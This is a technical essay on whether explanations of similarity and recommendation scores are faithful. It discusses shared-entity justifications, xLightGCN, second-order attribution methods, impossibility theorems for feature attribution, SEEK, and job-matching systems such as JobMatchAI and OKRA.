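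Ten methods then chose a path through the graph to explain each recommendation. Three were the ranking formulas ExpLOD, its extended version and PEM. Four used graph embeddings. They summed the embeddings of everything the user had liked, did the same for each path, and chose the path whose sum had the highest cosine similarity to the user's. The last three were the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, which newer models have since overtaken. Each prompt contained up to 50 of the user's most recent items and 40 candidate paths per recommendation. Unlike the other methods, the language models could avoid repeating themselves, because they received all five recommendations together.

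The results depend heavily on the dataset. Zanon and colleagues calculated an overall score by rescaling each of the three measures from 0 to 1 across the ten methods and averaging them. A language model came first for five of the six recommenders on MovieLens, but for only two of the six on LastFM.

On the separate measures, GPT-4o mini had the best recency for five recommenders on MovieLens, and language models had the most diverse explanations for all six on LastFM. Some of that diversity came from longer paths. With five explanations, the score can exceed 1 only if some contain more than one attribute, and GPT-3.5 reached 1.37. Language models led on popularity in only two of the twelve cases. Zanon and colleagues write that GPT-4o mini had the highest SEP on MovieLens, but in the values they report, it doesn't have the highest SEP for any recommender.

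There was no user study, and PEM's results suggest that one might have ranked the methods differently. Zanon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which users preferred the extended version of ExpLOD to the basic one, and PEM to both. Yet PEM had the lowest SEP of all ten methods in all twelve cases, so SEP may not measure what users like. PEM's overall score for the most-popular recommender on MovieLens was 0.35. It would rise to 0.68, close behind GPT-4o mini's 0.77, if unpopular entities were counted as better, which Balloccu and colleagues consider a reasonable choice.

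### Shared attributes for a recommender that ignores them

One of Zanon and colleagues' six recommenders suggests the most popular films, regardless of what a user likes. Its users still get explanations that connect their favourite films to the recommended ones through a shared genre or actor. These explanations leave out the real reason for each recommendation, which is that many people watched the film.

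The quality measures don't show whether recommendations were personalised. GPT-4o mini's explanations of the most-popular recommendations on MovieLens scored 0.132 for recency, 0.908 for diversity and 0.448 for popularity. Its explanations for EASE, the most accurate of the six recommenders, scored slightly lower on all three, at 0.129, 0.900 and 0.426. A job site that recommended the same vacancy to every visitor could likewise produce a neat list of shared skills for most of them.

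Musto and colleagues' second study raises the same problem with real users. They compared the three recommenders in pairs on every measure, and only 9 of the 90 comparisons showed a significant difference. They present this as a success, since the explanations worked whichever algorithm had made the recommendation. It can also mean that people couldn't tell from the explanations what the algorithm had done. With direct properties, people who received films from collaborative filtering gave an average of 3.62 to the statement that they understood why. For the content-based system the average was 3.56. Yet collaborative filtering had used no information about directors or genres. (It may have picked up their effects, if people with similar ratings liked the same directors.)

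"Regardless of algorithm" is also too strong. In music, transparency with direct properties averaged 3.03 under collaborative filtering and 3.63 under PageRank. Musto and colleagues report no significant difference there, but a gap of 0.6 on a five-point scale is not good evidence that the two are equal. The lists also differed in length. Book explanations contained an average of 1.83 direct properties out of a possible three under collaborative filtering and 2.78 under PageRank. A short list can be a weak sign that the recommender was using something else, though a user who sees only one list has nothing to compare it with.

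Defenders of justification can reply that they never promised to describe the algorithm. If you like Christopher Nolan's films, the fact that Nolan directed *Memento* is a reason to watch it, even if the site recommends *Memento* to everyone. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of the reasons. A program that looks only for things in common will usually find some, and it cannot report that a match is poor. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an approach that explains a complex recommender's choices using several simple ones. A site that used it could withhold the explanation when the simple recommenders disagreed with the complex one.

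True reasons can also be bad reasons for a particular person. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure, in which an explanation gets the facts right but contradicts the user's preferences. A list with SQL at the top will not persuade a hospital analyst who wants a new job to get away from SQL. Researchers can test for this without looking inside the model. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), for example, compares generated explanations with the reasons consumers gave.

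### When readers take a justification for an explanation

ExpLOD's wording makes it easy to mistake its reasons for the recommender's own. "I recommend you *Memento* since you like" a certain director sounds like an account of how the recommender decided. Musto and colleagues also built ExpLOD into a Telegram chatbot, where users could tap a "Why?" button. Users tapped it for 12.2% of recommendations, and the researchers think these users probably wanted to understand how the recommender behaved. In their abstract, however, the researchers say the framework can't explain that behaviour.

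The misunderstanding does little harm to a recruiter who only wants to know whether an interview is worthwhile, but it matters more to people who want to change the result. A job seeker who sees SQL at the top of every list may take an SQL course to get better matches, when a different job title on her profile would have improved them more. An engineer who reads the same lists to find out why the model makes strange matches could spend a long time studying the wrong features.

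More careful wording would help. A list drawn from the graph alone can support "both jobs require SQL", but not "we matched these jobs because both require SQL", which is a claim about the model. Even the careful version may mislead if placed directly under a similarity score. Musto and colleagues' questionnaire can't show how often this happens, because it asked people whether they understood why they received a recommendation, but not what they thought the reason was.

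## The view that an explanation must come from the model's own calculation

Suppose a software fault made the job site's text encoder read only the first two words of every advertisement. The scores would be nearly useless, but the lists of shared skills wouldn't change, because they come from the graph. An explanation can reveal a model's mistakes only if it changes when the model changes. For people who want explanations to come from the model's own calculation, as Daza and colleagues do, this is the main argument against lists that merely justify a match.

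In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) add a practical reason for this view. Checking a similarity model against human judgements is laborious because someone has to give exact scores to many pairs. Explaining a single pair can expose a problem at once. For example, they found that one model based part of its similarity score for two astronomical tables on the tables' borders. A single pair can show that such a problem exists, but not how common it is.

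### Same-entity and cross-entity terms

The easiest model to explain this way is one that embeds each item by adding up the vectors of its entities, as the toy model does. If vᵢ is the vector of entity i, the dot product of A and B is

A · B = Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where i runs over the entities of A and j over those of B. The sum pairs every entity of A with every entity of B. When i and j are the same entity, the term is that entity's squared length, and we can call it a same-entity term. All the others are cross-entity terms. A shared-entity list covers only the same-entity terms. Eberle and colleagues derive the same kind of double sum for any model that computes its embeddings by a linear formula.

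In the toy model the cross-entity terms were all zero, because the skill vectors were perpendicular. Suppose instead that the fraud analyst's job requires PostgreSQL, a database program that uses SQL, where it used to require SQL itself. Let the PostgreSQL vector have a squared length of 1, a dot product of 0.8 with the SQL vector, and a dot product of zero with the rest. The table shows the terms, with the hospital data analyst's skills in the rows and the fraud analyst's in the columns. (The jobs' other skills contribute nothing.)

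| | Communication | Spreadsheets | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Spreadsheets | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| SQL | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The dot product falls only from 8 to 7.8, and the cosine from 0.73 to 0.71, but the list loses SQL, which most of the ranking formulas put first. The score still includes the 0.8, even though the two jobs no longer share a database skill.

Cross-entity terms matter more when items have many entities. Take two jobs with 30 skills each, 10 of them shared. The double sum has 900 terms, of which 10 are same-entity terms. If each of those is 1 and the other 890 average 0.05, the cross-entity terms add up to 44.5, and even a complete list of the ten shared skills accounts for only 18% of the score. The 0.05 could come from related skills, such as SQL and PostgreSQL, or from a component that all skill vectors have in common, in which case any two jobs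 with 30 skills each would get the same 44.5. A designer would want to know which it is but couldn't tell from the list of shared skills.

Cosine similarity divides every term by the same number, so the proportions stay the same. If some terms are negative, the terms for the shared entities can add up to more than the whole score.

### xLightGCN

LightGCN, an influential recommender, is linear in this way, so a program can decompose its scores exactly. Johnson and Cohen (2026) describe a method for doing so in *xLightGCN*.

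LightGCN's graph links users to the items they have bought, viewed or clicked on. Every node starts with a learned embedding. In each layer, a node's new embedding is the sum of its neighbours' embeddings, each divided by √(d × d′), where d and d′ are the degrees of the node and the neighbour. The final embedding is a weighted sum of the embeddings from all the layers, and a user's score for an item is the dot product of their final embeddings. LightGCN leaves out the learned transformations and nonlinear functions that graph neural networks usually apply in each layer.

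Since every step only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, the final embedding of user u is a weighted sum of initial embeddings e₀:

e(u) = Σ c(u, v) × e₀(v)

The sum covers all nodes within a limited distance of u, usually two to four steps. The coefficient c(u, v) combines the weights along all the routes between v and u, and a program can compute it by passing single numbers through the same layers. The embedding of item i has the same form, so the score is again a double sum, now over nodes near the user and nodes near the item.

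xLightGCN doesn't list the pairs in this sum. For each node v near the user, it calculates

contribution of v = c(u, v) × [e₀(v) · e(i)]

which adds up all the pairs that v belongs to. A positive contribution raises the score and a negative one lowers it. The program repeats this for the nodes near the item. The contributions on each side add up to the full score, so a reader should not add the two sides together. On each side, the program keeps the k nodes with the largest contributions, ignoring the sign, and draws a path from each to the user or the item.

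It then computes both embeddings again from the kept nodes alone and takes their dot product. If s is the full score and s′ this truncated score, then

- residual R = s − s′
- fidelity F = 1 − |R| / (|s| + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Fidelity is 1 when the kept nodes reproduce the score and has no lower limit.

Johnson and Cohen's example comes from Gowalla, a dataset for recommending places to visit. The full score is 1.9147 and the truncated score, with k = 15, is 1.3250, which leaves a residual of 0.5897 and gives a fidelity of 0.69. A reader has to take in up to 30 nodes and their paths, and the explanation still leaves out about 31% of the score.

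They also averaged the fidelity over 100 randomly chosen user-item pairs, for values of k up to 100. Fidelity rose with k, but by less and less, which they take as a sign that a few influential nodes explain most of a prediction. I would trust this more if they had tested places that the model recommended, since those are the scores people want explained. Random pairs may also include scores near zero, where even a small residual can make fidelity low. For example, a score of 0.05 with a residual of 0.10 gives a fidelity of −1. Fidelity can also be high when the explanation omits large contributions. If the omitted nodes contribute 0.9 and −0.9, these cancel and the fidelity is a perfect 1.

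The nodes in this example are users and places, but the same arithmetic on a graph of jobs and skills would give each skill's contribution. Suppose a one-layer version scored the two analysts' original jobs, with the toy model's skill vectors as initial embeddings. Each shared skill would contribute the squared length of its vector, divided by n, the number of jobs that require it, and by a factor that is the same for all skills. SQL would supply 48% of the score, spreadsheets 29% and communication 24%. Listing the rarest skill first would give the right order for this model, because the model's own calculation discounts common skills.

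The method depends on LightGCN's linearity, and Johnson and Cohen say that it doesn't apply directly to other graph neural networks. They accept this limitation in exchange for an exact calculation. Methods for more general networks typically search for a part of the graph that preserves the prediction. Daza and colleagues use gradients on the graph's edges instead.

### Why a text encoder needs attributions to pairs

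Text encoders are far from linear. To explain them, researchers use attribution, which divides a model's output into amounts credited to parts of its input. Most attribution methods give each word a single number, but Opitz and colleagues explain that this is not enough for a similarity score, because the score comes from multiplying the two embeddings. For example, "SQL" in one advertisement may raise the score only because the other mentions databases. Second-order attribution therefore gives a number to each pairing of a word from one text with a word from the other.

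*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends a standard method called integrated gradients to Siamese encoders, which embed both inputs with the same network. Integrated gradients starts from an uninformative reference input, such as a text made of padding tokens, and moves in small steps to the real input. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each input number. The attribution of an input number is the output's average sensitivity to it, multiplied by how much the number changed from the reference input to the real one. The attributions add up to the total change in the output.

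For a pair of texts, Möller and colleagues measure these sensitivities for every coordinate of both embeddings and collect the averages in two matrices, Jₐ and J_b, which they call integrated Jacobians. The score is then

f(a, b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (a − r)ᵢ × (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ × (b − r)ⱼ

where a and b are the inputs and r is the reference. Adding up the terms that belong to the same two tokens gives a grid with one text's tokens in the rows and the other's in the columns. In effect, the method writes each embedding as a sum of one vector per token, which brings back the double sum over skills with tokens in their place. These vectors are valid only for one text and one reference, though, whereas the toy model's SQL vector is the same in every job.

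The sum of the terms is guaranteed to approach the score as the number of steps grows, and a program can measure the remaining error for any number of steps. In one example with a score of 0.82, the error was 0.001 after 500 steps. The grid connected "not … good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

This guarantee requires changes to the model. The reference has to score zero with everything, so Möller and colleagues subtract its embedding from every embedding. This gives the reference a length of zero, and cosine divides by length, so they replace cosine with the dot product and fine-tune the model to suit. For their best model, the correlation between cosine scores and human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9 (100 is perfect agreement), a loss they call modest. But the correlation was 82.6 for the dot product, which is the score the attributions explain.

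A precise explanation also takes more computation at layers closer to the input. In the same model, which has twelve layers, 50 steps were enough for an error of about 0.005 at layer 9, while layer 7 needed 1,000 steps for an error of about 0.002. At layers nearer the input, the error hadn't begun to converge after 2,500 steps. Another model did much better, with an error of about 0.01 at the input itself. Where only the deep layers are practical to compute, the explanation is about token representations that have already absorbed much of their context, so the row for "SQL" may partly reflect the words around it.

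The results suggest that a short list of token pairs can't reliably explain a similarity score. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues needed at least 78% of all token pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. Two ten-token sentences have 100 token pairs, so a dependable explanation would list about 78 of them.

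In *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024), the same researchers later made the method work without fine-tuning by giving up exact sums. Opitz and colleagues report that the approximate attributions correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends the approach to models that compare text with images, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses it to predict where people will look.

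### BiLRP

BiLRP, which Eberle and colleagues introduced for images, produces the same kind of grid by another route. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP takes one number from the top of a network and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed. BiLRP does this for every coordinate of both embeddings. If R(i, m) is the share of coordinate m that LRP gives to token i, the attribution to tokens i and j is

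R(i, j) = Σₘ R(i, m) × R(j, m)

Vasileiou and Eberle adapted BiLRP to text in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024). A pair of sentences with 768-coordinate embeddings needs 1,536 backward passes, which took about two minutes on a 12 GB graphics card. The passes for one text don't depend on the other text, so a site could store their results. At roughly a minute each, 1,000 short job descriptions would take about 17 hours. Explaining any of the 499,500 pairs would then take only multiplication and addition.

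BiLRP's attributions add up exactly to the score in networks with rectifier units and no bias terms (constants added within a layer). Transformers, the networks behind most text encoders, have bias terms, so part of the score is not attributed to any token pair. Vasileiou and Eberle also treat the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, as fixed numbers. This makes the explanations more accurate in practice, but it leaves out a word's influence on how much attention other words receive.

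The correct explanation for a real model is rarely known, so both teams built artificial tasks. Vasileiou and Eberle trained an encoder to count the nouns that two sentences share, and compared the attributions with the actual matches. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for a comparison of the token embeddings and 0.62 for a simpler method based on second derivatives. Eberle and colleagues used the task of counting matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP again performed best, with a well-chosen value of γ, a setting that shifts credit towards positive contributions. For real pairs, there is no known correct explanation to guide that choice.

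*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) takes a third approach, using game theory to estimate how much two parts of the input contribute together, beyond what each contributes alone.

### From token pairs to entities

None of these methods produces a list of skills. To get one, a program would have to find the tokens that name each skill and add up the attributions between the tokens of one skill and those of another. Adding is better than averaging here. Suppose an encoder splits "PostgreSQL" into "Post", "gre" and "SQL", whose attributions with "SQL" in the other text are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.09. Their sum of 0.12 keeps the total intact. Their average is 0.04, which would make skills with long names look unimportant. (Möller and colleagues do average tokens into words, but only to compare parts of speech.)

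The result would be a grid like the earlier one for the two analysts, with each shared skill in the cell where its row and column cross. The grid would also need a row and a column for everything that isn't a skill, including "analyst" and the markers that encoders insert to separate texts. In one of Vasileiou and Eberle's models, the pairing of these markers had the strongest positive effect. A program that left out this row and column would again show only the reasons that look sensible.

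Grouping also loses information when attributions cancel out. If two attributions in a group are 0.10 and −0.09, they add up to 0.01, and a skill name that strongly affected the score in both directions would seem irrelevant. A skill can also be in the graph but not named in the text. If the fraud analyst's advertisement says "query our databases", the edge to SQL is correct, but there is no "SQL" token to credit. The program would have to decide that the phrase means SQL, and the explanation would then depend on that decision as well as on the model.

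### When the score itself is arbitrary

An explanation may describe the calculation perfectly when the number it arrives at means little. The result from Steck and colleagues mentioned earlier, that some models can have different cosines but identical predictions, raises this problem. Their recommenders make predictions from XABᵀ, where X records past choices, the rows of XA are user embeddings and the rows of B are item embeddings. One common training objective is to minimise

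‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The first part measures the prediction error, and the second discourages large values. Both depend on A and B only through the product ABᵀ. If D is a matrix that multiplies each dimension by a chosen number, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ changes the angles between item embeddings but not the objective, because AD × D⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ.

For example, suppose two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (3, 2). The user's predicted scores are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the items' first coordinate by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 changes the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (1, 2). The predicted scores are still 5 and 1, but the cosine is now 0.8. A double sum would explain either cosine correctly, although the data provide no basis for preferring one to the other.

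The extreme case, in which every pair of different items has a cosine of zero, requires embeddings with as many dimensions as there are items, but the problem remains with fewer. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items with 50-dimensional embeddings, and reasonable choices of D gave very different patterns of similarity. A second objective, which penalises the user and item embeddings separately, has only one solution apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. But the first objective tends to predict better, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether the second one's cosines are good measures of similarity.

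Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) accepts the result but attributes it to the training. Keeping every item embedding at length 1 during training rules out most rescalings, because they would change the lengths. Bouhsine notes that many text encoders normalise their embeddings this way during training, and warns that normalising afterwards doesn't help. Steck and colleagues also suggest training on cosine, so the two sides disagree mainly about emphasis.

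However, Bouhsine's proof that no rescaling can change the cosines while keeping every item at length 1 has a gap. Items at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have length 1 and a cosine of 0.28. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3/4 and the second by 4/3 moves them to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which also have length 1 but a cosine of −0.28. Such exceptions need a special arrangement of the items and are unlikely in a large, varied catalogue, so the practical advice still seems sound.

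Under this view, explanations should address a score that training determines. xLightGCN does this because it explains the same dot product that LightGCN uses to make its predictions.

### What attributions can't tell us about nearby cases

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general objection. It proves that many standard attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how changing a feature will change the score. People often use attributions to make such predictions, for example by inferring from a large positive attribution for "SQL" that more SQL should raise the score.

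The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, two popular methods, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition.

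A model with one feature illustrates the problem. Suppose its output is 0 at the baseline value of 0 and 1 at the actual value of 1. A complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1, whatever the output does in between. The output might reach 1 halfway and stay flat, so that small changes near the actual value have no effect, or it might rise to 2 and fall back to 1, so that a further increase in the feature lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, the class contains a model that has both.

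In the worst case, a test based only on the attribution can therefore do no better than random guessing. If it is guaranteed to identify at least 70% of the models that react to a feature, it can't be guaranteed to rule out more than 30% of those that don't. To see how attribution methods perform in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

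The theorem is about models with a single input, but it also applies to attributions to pairs. Adding up a token's integrated-Jacobian attributions over all the tokens of the other text gives its ordinary integrated gradient with the other text held fixed. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a similar relation for other second-order attributions. The theorem doesn't cover BiLRP when its attributions don't add up exactly, but that is little reason to trust it more.

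The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. If a model adds up skill vectors and scores pairs by dot product, deleting a skill from one job lowers the score by exactly that skill's row total in the grid. The proof also assumes that features vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but a feature such as whether a job requires SQL has only two.

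They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a reasonably smooth model reacts to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. That is a lot of runs for one explanation, but testing whether a score depends on three listed skills takes far fewer.

Later work has mostly accepted the theorem and tried to work within its limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions, if they involve one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. This gives some support to grouping tokens into skills, provided that the groups match the way the model combines its inputs. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) finds that the usual requirements,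 including completeness and linearity, tend to lead to similar attributions, so a new method that meets them all is unlikely to avoid the theorem's limits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a checklist for reporting choices that users seldom see, such as the baseline and the path from it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a further limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If SQL and database design nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a model that relies on SQL and the next an equally good model that relies on database design. A faithful ranking must therefore differ between the two models. Averaging over many models gives a steadier ranking, but it no longer describes the model that scored the pair. Someone who wants to know what that model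 relied on should probably accept the instability, because it reflects a real difference between the models.

Möller and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their attributions were "provably correct", because they add up to the score. Many other grids of attributions add up to the same score, including those that the same method produces from a different reference input. In a 2025 survey, Opitz and colleagues, including Möller, concluded that no method is guaranteed to be faithful and that none gives the one true explanation of a score. They recommended treating each method as an independent piece of evidence. For instance, several kinds of study suggest that text encoders don't take enough account of negation. Agreement between integrated Jacobians and BiLRP is weaker evidence than it looks, because both multiply two matrices that trace the embeddings back to the tokens, so they could go wrong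 in the same way.

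## The view that shared entities should be built into the score

The hackathon entry described earlier gives bus drivers and private chauffeurs a similarity score of 22/35, or 0.63. Readers can see where the score comes from by reading the list of 22 shared skills. If one of those skills turned out to be an error, correcting it would lower the score to 21/35, or 0.60. The list explains the score without a separate procedure whose faithfulness would need to be checked.

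Building shared entities into the score doesn't guarantee that the score is meaningful, since the ratio counts a generic skill as much as a specialised one. A designer still has to choose weights, and here they change the score as well as the order of the list. Some researchers have a trained model set the weights. The model can weigh shared entities better than a simple count does, but it is harder to understand.

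### How SEEK represents a pair

*Explainable Representations for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Sousa, Silva and Pesquita, 2023) describes SEEK, which predicts whether two proteins interact or whether a gene is associated with a disease. SEEK outputs a yes or no with a probability, not a similarity score, but it is useful here because its classifier uses only what the two items share as input.

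The usual method embeds each protein, combines the two embeddings and passes the result to a classifier. SEEK describes the pair by classes from an ontology instead. For proteins this is the Gene Ontology, which covers about 50,000 functions, processes and parts of the cell. The procedure is as follows:

1. A standard graph-embedding method learns an embedding for every class in the ontology.
2. For each protein, the program collects the classes that describe it and all the more general classes above them. The classes in both collections are the pair's common ancestors.
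3. The program drops any common ancestor that merely generalises another one. Those that remain are called disjoint common ancestors, because none of them contains another.
4. The program averages the embeddings of the disjoint common ancestors and passes the average to the classifier.

In one example, two proteins have the disjoint common ancestors "calcium ion binding" and "cellular anatomical entity". Broader classes such as "binding" are excluded because "calcium ion binding" already implies them. "Cellular anatomical entity" is very general, but it stays because the proteins share no class beneath it. Resnik's measure would use only the more informative of the two classes.

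Sousa and colleagues call these classes shared semantic aspects. Two protein pairs with the same shared aspects always get the same prediction, however much the proteins differ in other ways. The average also doesn't reflect the number of aspects, so sharing ten doesn't in itself count for more than sharing one.

### SEEK's accuracy

Sousa and colleagues tested SEEK on 47,142 protein pairs and 16,378 gene-disease pairs. Half of each set were known relations and half were not. They combined five embedding methods with three classifiers, and compared SEEK with a baseline that multiplies the two items' own embeddings position by position. The table shows F1 scores for one of the classifiers, XGBoost. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

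| Embedding method | Proteins, baseline | Proteins, SEEK | Genes and diseases, baseline | Genes and diseases, SEEK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDF2Vec | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
| OWL2Vec* | 0.888 | 0.929 | 0.688 | 0.728 |
| distMult | 0.902 | 0.912 | 0.704 | 0.722 |
| TransE | 0.638 | 0.913 | 0.524 | 0.721 |
| TransH | 0.637 | 0.919 | 0.510 | 0.726 |

Across all three classifiers, SEEK scored higher than the baseline in 14 of 15 combinations for proteins. The exception was distMult with a neural network, where SEEK scored 0.888 and the baseline 0.896. For genes and diseases, SEEK scored higher in 12 of 15 combinations, scoring lower twice with RDF2Vec and once with distMult.

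SEEK's largest gains are weak evidence for the method, because they are over TransE and TransH baselines that had barely learned the task. With a neural network, both baselines scored 0.333, the score a classifier gets on balanced data by giving every pair the same answer. It is fairer to compare the best version of each method. For proteins, SEEK scores 0.931 and the baseline 0.910, but for genes and diseases the baseline is slightly ahead, at 0.740 to 0.737.

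SEEK also makes different mistakes. With the three stronger embedding methods, its precision on gene-disease associations was higher in all nine combinations, but its recall was lower in seven, perhaps because some real associations don't show up in the classes that a gene and a disease share.

### Many sufficient aspects, few necessary ones

The aspects are only what the classifier could have used, so SEEK runs two tests on each prediction to find which ones mattered. One test removes each aspect in turn, averages the rest and classifies the pair again. An aspect is necessary if removing it changes the answer. The other test gives the classifier each aspect alone, and an aspect is sufficient if the answer stays the same. Neither test requires retraining, because the class embeddings stay fixed.

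On average, protein pairs share 9.1 aspects, of which 5.3 to 6.3 are sufficient but only 0.3 to 0.4 are necessary, depending on the embedding method and classifier. More than half of the pairs therefore have no necessary aspect. Gene-disease pairs share an average of 8.5 aspects, with 5.5 to 6.0 sufficient and 0.5 to 0.7 necessary. Sousa and colleagues write that sufficient explanations make up roughly 30% of the shared aspects, but their averages imply about 60% to 70%.

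The gap between the two counts comes from redundancy. If m is the average of n embeddings, removing an embedding d changes the average to

m + (m − d) / (n − 1)

With nine aspects, the average moves by only an eighth of the distance between m and d. Sousa and colleagues point out that it moves even less if d resembles the other aspects.

A simple classifier shows how this can produce such numbers. Suppose it gives each aspect a value and predicts an interaction when the average is above zero. A pair has six aspects worth +1 and three worth −1, so the average is 3/9, or 0.33, and the classifier predicts an interaction. It would make the same prediction from any one of the six positive aspects alone, so each is sufficient. Removing any one of them leaves an average of 2/8, or 0.25, which is still above zero, so none is necessary. But removing all six would reverse the prediction.

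An aspect can therefore matter without being necessary. "Sufficient" is also a weaker label than it sounds, because if the classifier answered at random when given a single aspect, about half of all aspects would count as sufficient, or 4.5 of the 9.1. The actual figure of 5.3 to 6.3 is not far above that. Neither label gives a short list of reasons, since the sufficient aspects are most of what the proteins share and there are usually no necessary ones.

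Sousa and colleagues also test the necessary aspects as a group. They take correct predictions, remove all of each pair's necessary aspects and measure F1 again. F1 falls by 0.11 to 0.15 for proteins and by 0.23 to 0.27 for genes and diseases. Most predictions remain correct, as expected when so many pairs have no necessary aspect to remove.

Their test of the sufficient aspects is harder to make sense of. They take only the pairs that the model got wrong and represent each by its sufficient aspects alone. They report that F1 rises from 0 to 0.945–1 for proteins and 0.885–0.993 for genes and diseases. They treat high values as evidence of good explanations.

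This contradicts their definition. A sufficient aspect keeps the model's answer the same, so when that answer is wrong, every sufficient aspect gives the wrong answer by itself. Averaging them should usually give the wrong answer too, and with the simple classifier above it always would, so F1 should stay near 0. The researchers may have measured agreement with the model's original answer, which would make values near 1 almost automatic. Or they may have used aspects that lead to the correct answer, but by definition those aspects are not sufficient. Either way, these figures are not evidence that the sufficient aspects explain the predictions.

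The individual examples are more encouraging. For paxillin and integrin α-4, two proteins known to bind tightly, SEEK identifies aspects including focal adhesion, cell migration and integrin binding, which fit what biologists know about the interaction.

### Job matching with six factors

Recruitment gives designers a practical reason to want scores they can take apart. European Union law classes AI in recruitment as high-risk and requires it to be explainable. *JobMatchAI* responds with a score, called a utility function, that adds up six factors, each between 0 and 1:

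U = 0.35 × skills + 0.25 × experience + 0.15 × location + 0.10 × salary + 0.10 × semantic similarity + 0.05 × company fit

The skills factor is the Jaccard similarity of the candidate's and the job's skills, plus a bonus for skills that are related in the graph. Users can change the weights with sliders, and the ranking updates immediately.

Suppose the hospital data analyst applies for the fraud analyst's job. The Jaccard similarity of the two jobs' skills was 0.5 in the earlier example, and we can leave out the bonus. If experience and location score 1, salary 0.8, semantic similarity 0.73 and company fit 0.6, then

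U = 0.175 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.073 + 0.03 = 0.758

Each amount is exactly what that factor contributed to the score. The shared skills account for 23% of it, so listing only those skills would leave the other 77% unexplained.

However, the semantic factor is the cosine between two text embeddings. Another applicant with a cosine of 0.40 and the same values for the other factors would have a total of 0.725. The difference could cost that applicant a place in the ranking, and the only explanation would be that the texts were less similar. The unexplained part is small, but it raises the same question about embedding similarity that the six factors were meant to avoid.

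Embeddings also influence which jobs get a score. The program finds candidates by keyword search, graph search and embedding similarity, then merges the results. A job that isn't on the merged list gets no utility score and no explanation. The top 100 of the merged list included only 35% of the relevant jobs, compared with 57% for keyword search alone.

A language model turns the six factor scores and the supporting graph paths into a short text. It isn't given the résumé or the advertisement, and it has no influence on the score. An audit of 95 of these texts found no unsupported claims, and 86 of the 91 texts that had a weakness to report mentioned it. But only 67 of the 95 mentioned the factor that contributed most. The texts mentioned it in 94% of strong matches and in fewer than 60% of the others, where the language model tended to focus on what didn't fit. The audit searched for keywords,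 so it may have missed indirect mentions. The text can therefore leave out the largest part of a score even when the score is completely open, though users can compare the text with the factor scores shown beside it.

The six factors did not appear to make the ranking worse. *JobMatchAI* measures ranking quality by nDCG, which has a maximum of 1 and gives more credit for good results near the top. Over the first ten results, nDCG was 0.756 for keyword search, 0.780 for the three searches combined and 0.810 after ranking by utility. The confidence intervals are about 0.20 wide, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

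### OKRA and two-sided scores

OKRA puts the graph into the calculation without reducing the score to a sum of factors. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2025), in *OKRA*, designed it for three groups: job seekers, company representatives and the recruiters who bring them together. A knowledge graph holds skills, languages, work experience and the texts of CVs and vacancies. For each candidate and vacancy, the program extracts a small part of the graph by random walks of up to seven steps. A graph neural network then produces one matching score from the candidate's side and another from the company's, and combines them in a harmonic mean:

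final score = 2ab / (a + b)

A candidate-side score of 90 and a company-side score of 30 give 45, whereas the ordinary average is 60. Schellingerhout and colleagues want the lower score to count for more because a job that someone would love but has little chance of getting is not a useful recommendation. However, each score can range from −100 to 100, and the formula can rank pairs wrongly when one score is negative. Scores of 50 and −40 give −400, while the worse pair of 40 and −50 gives +400. The published description doesn't mention a safeguard against this.

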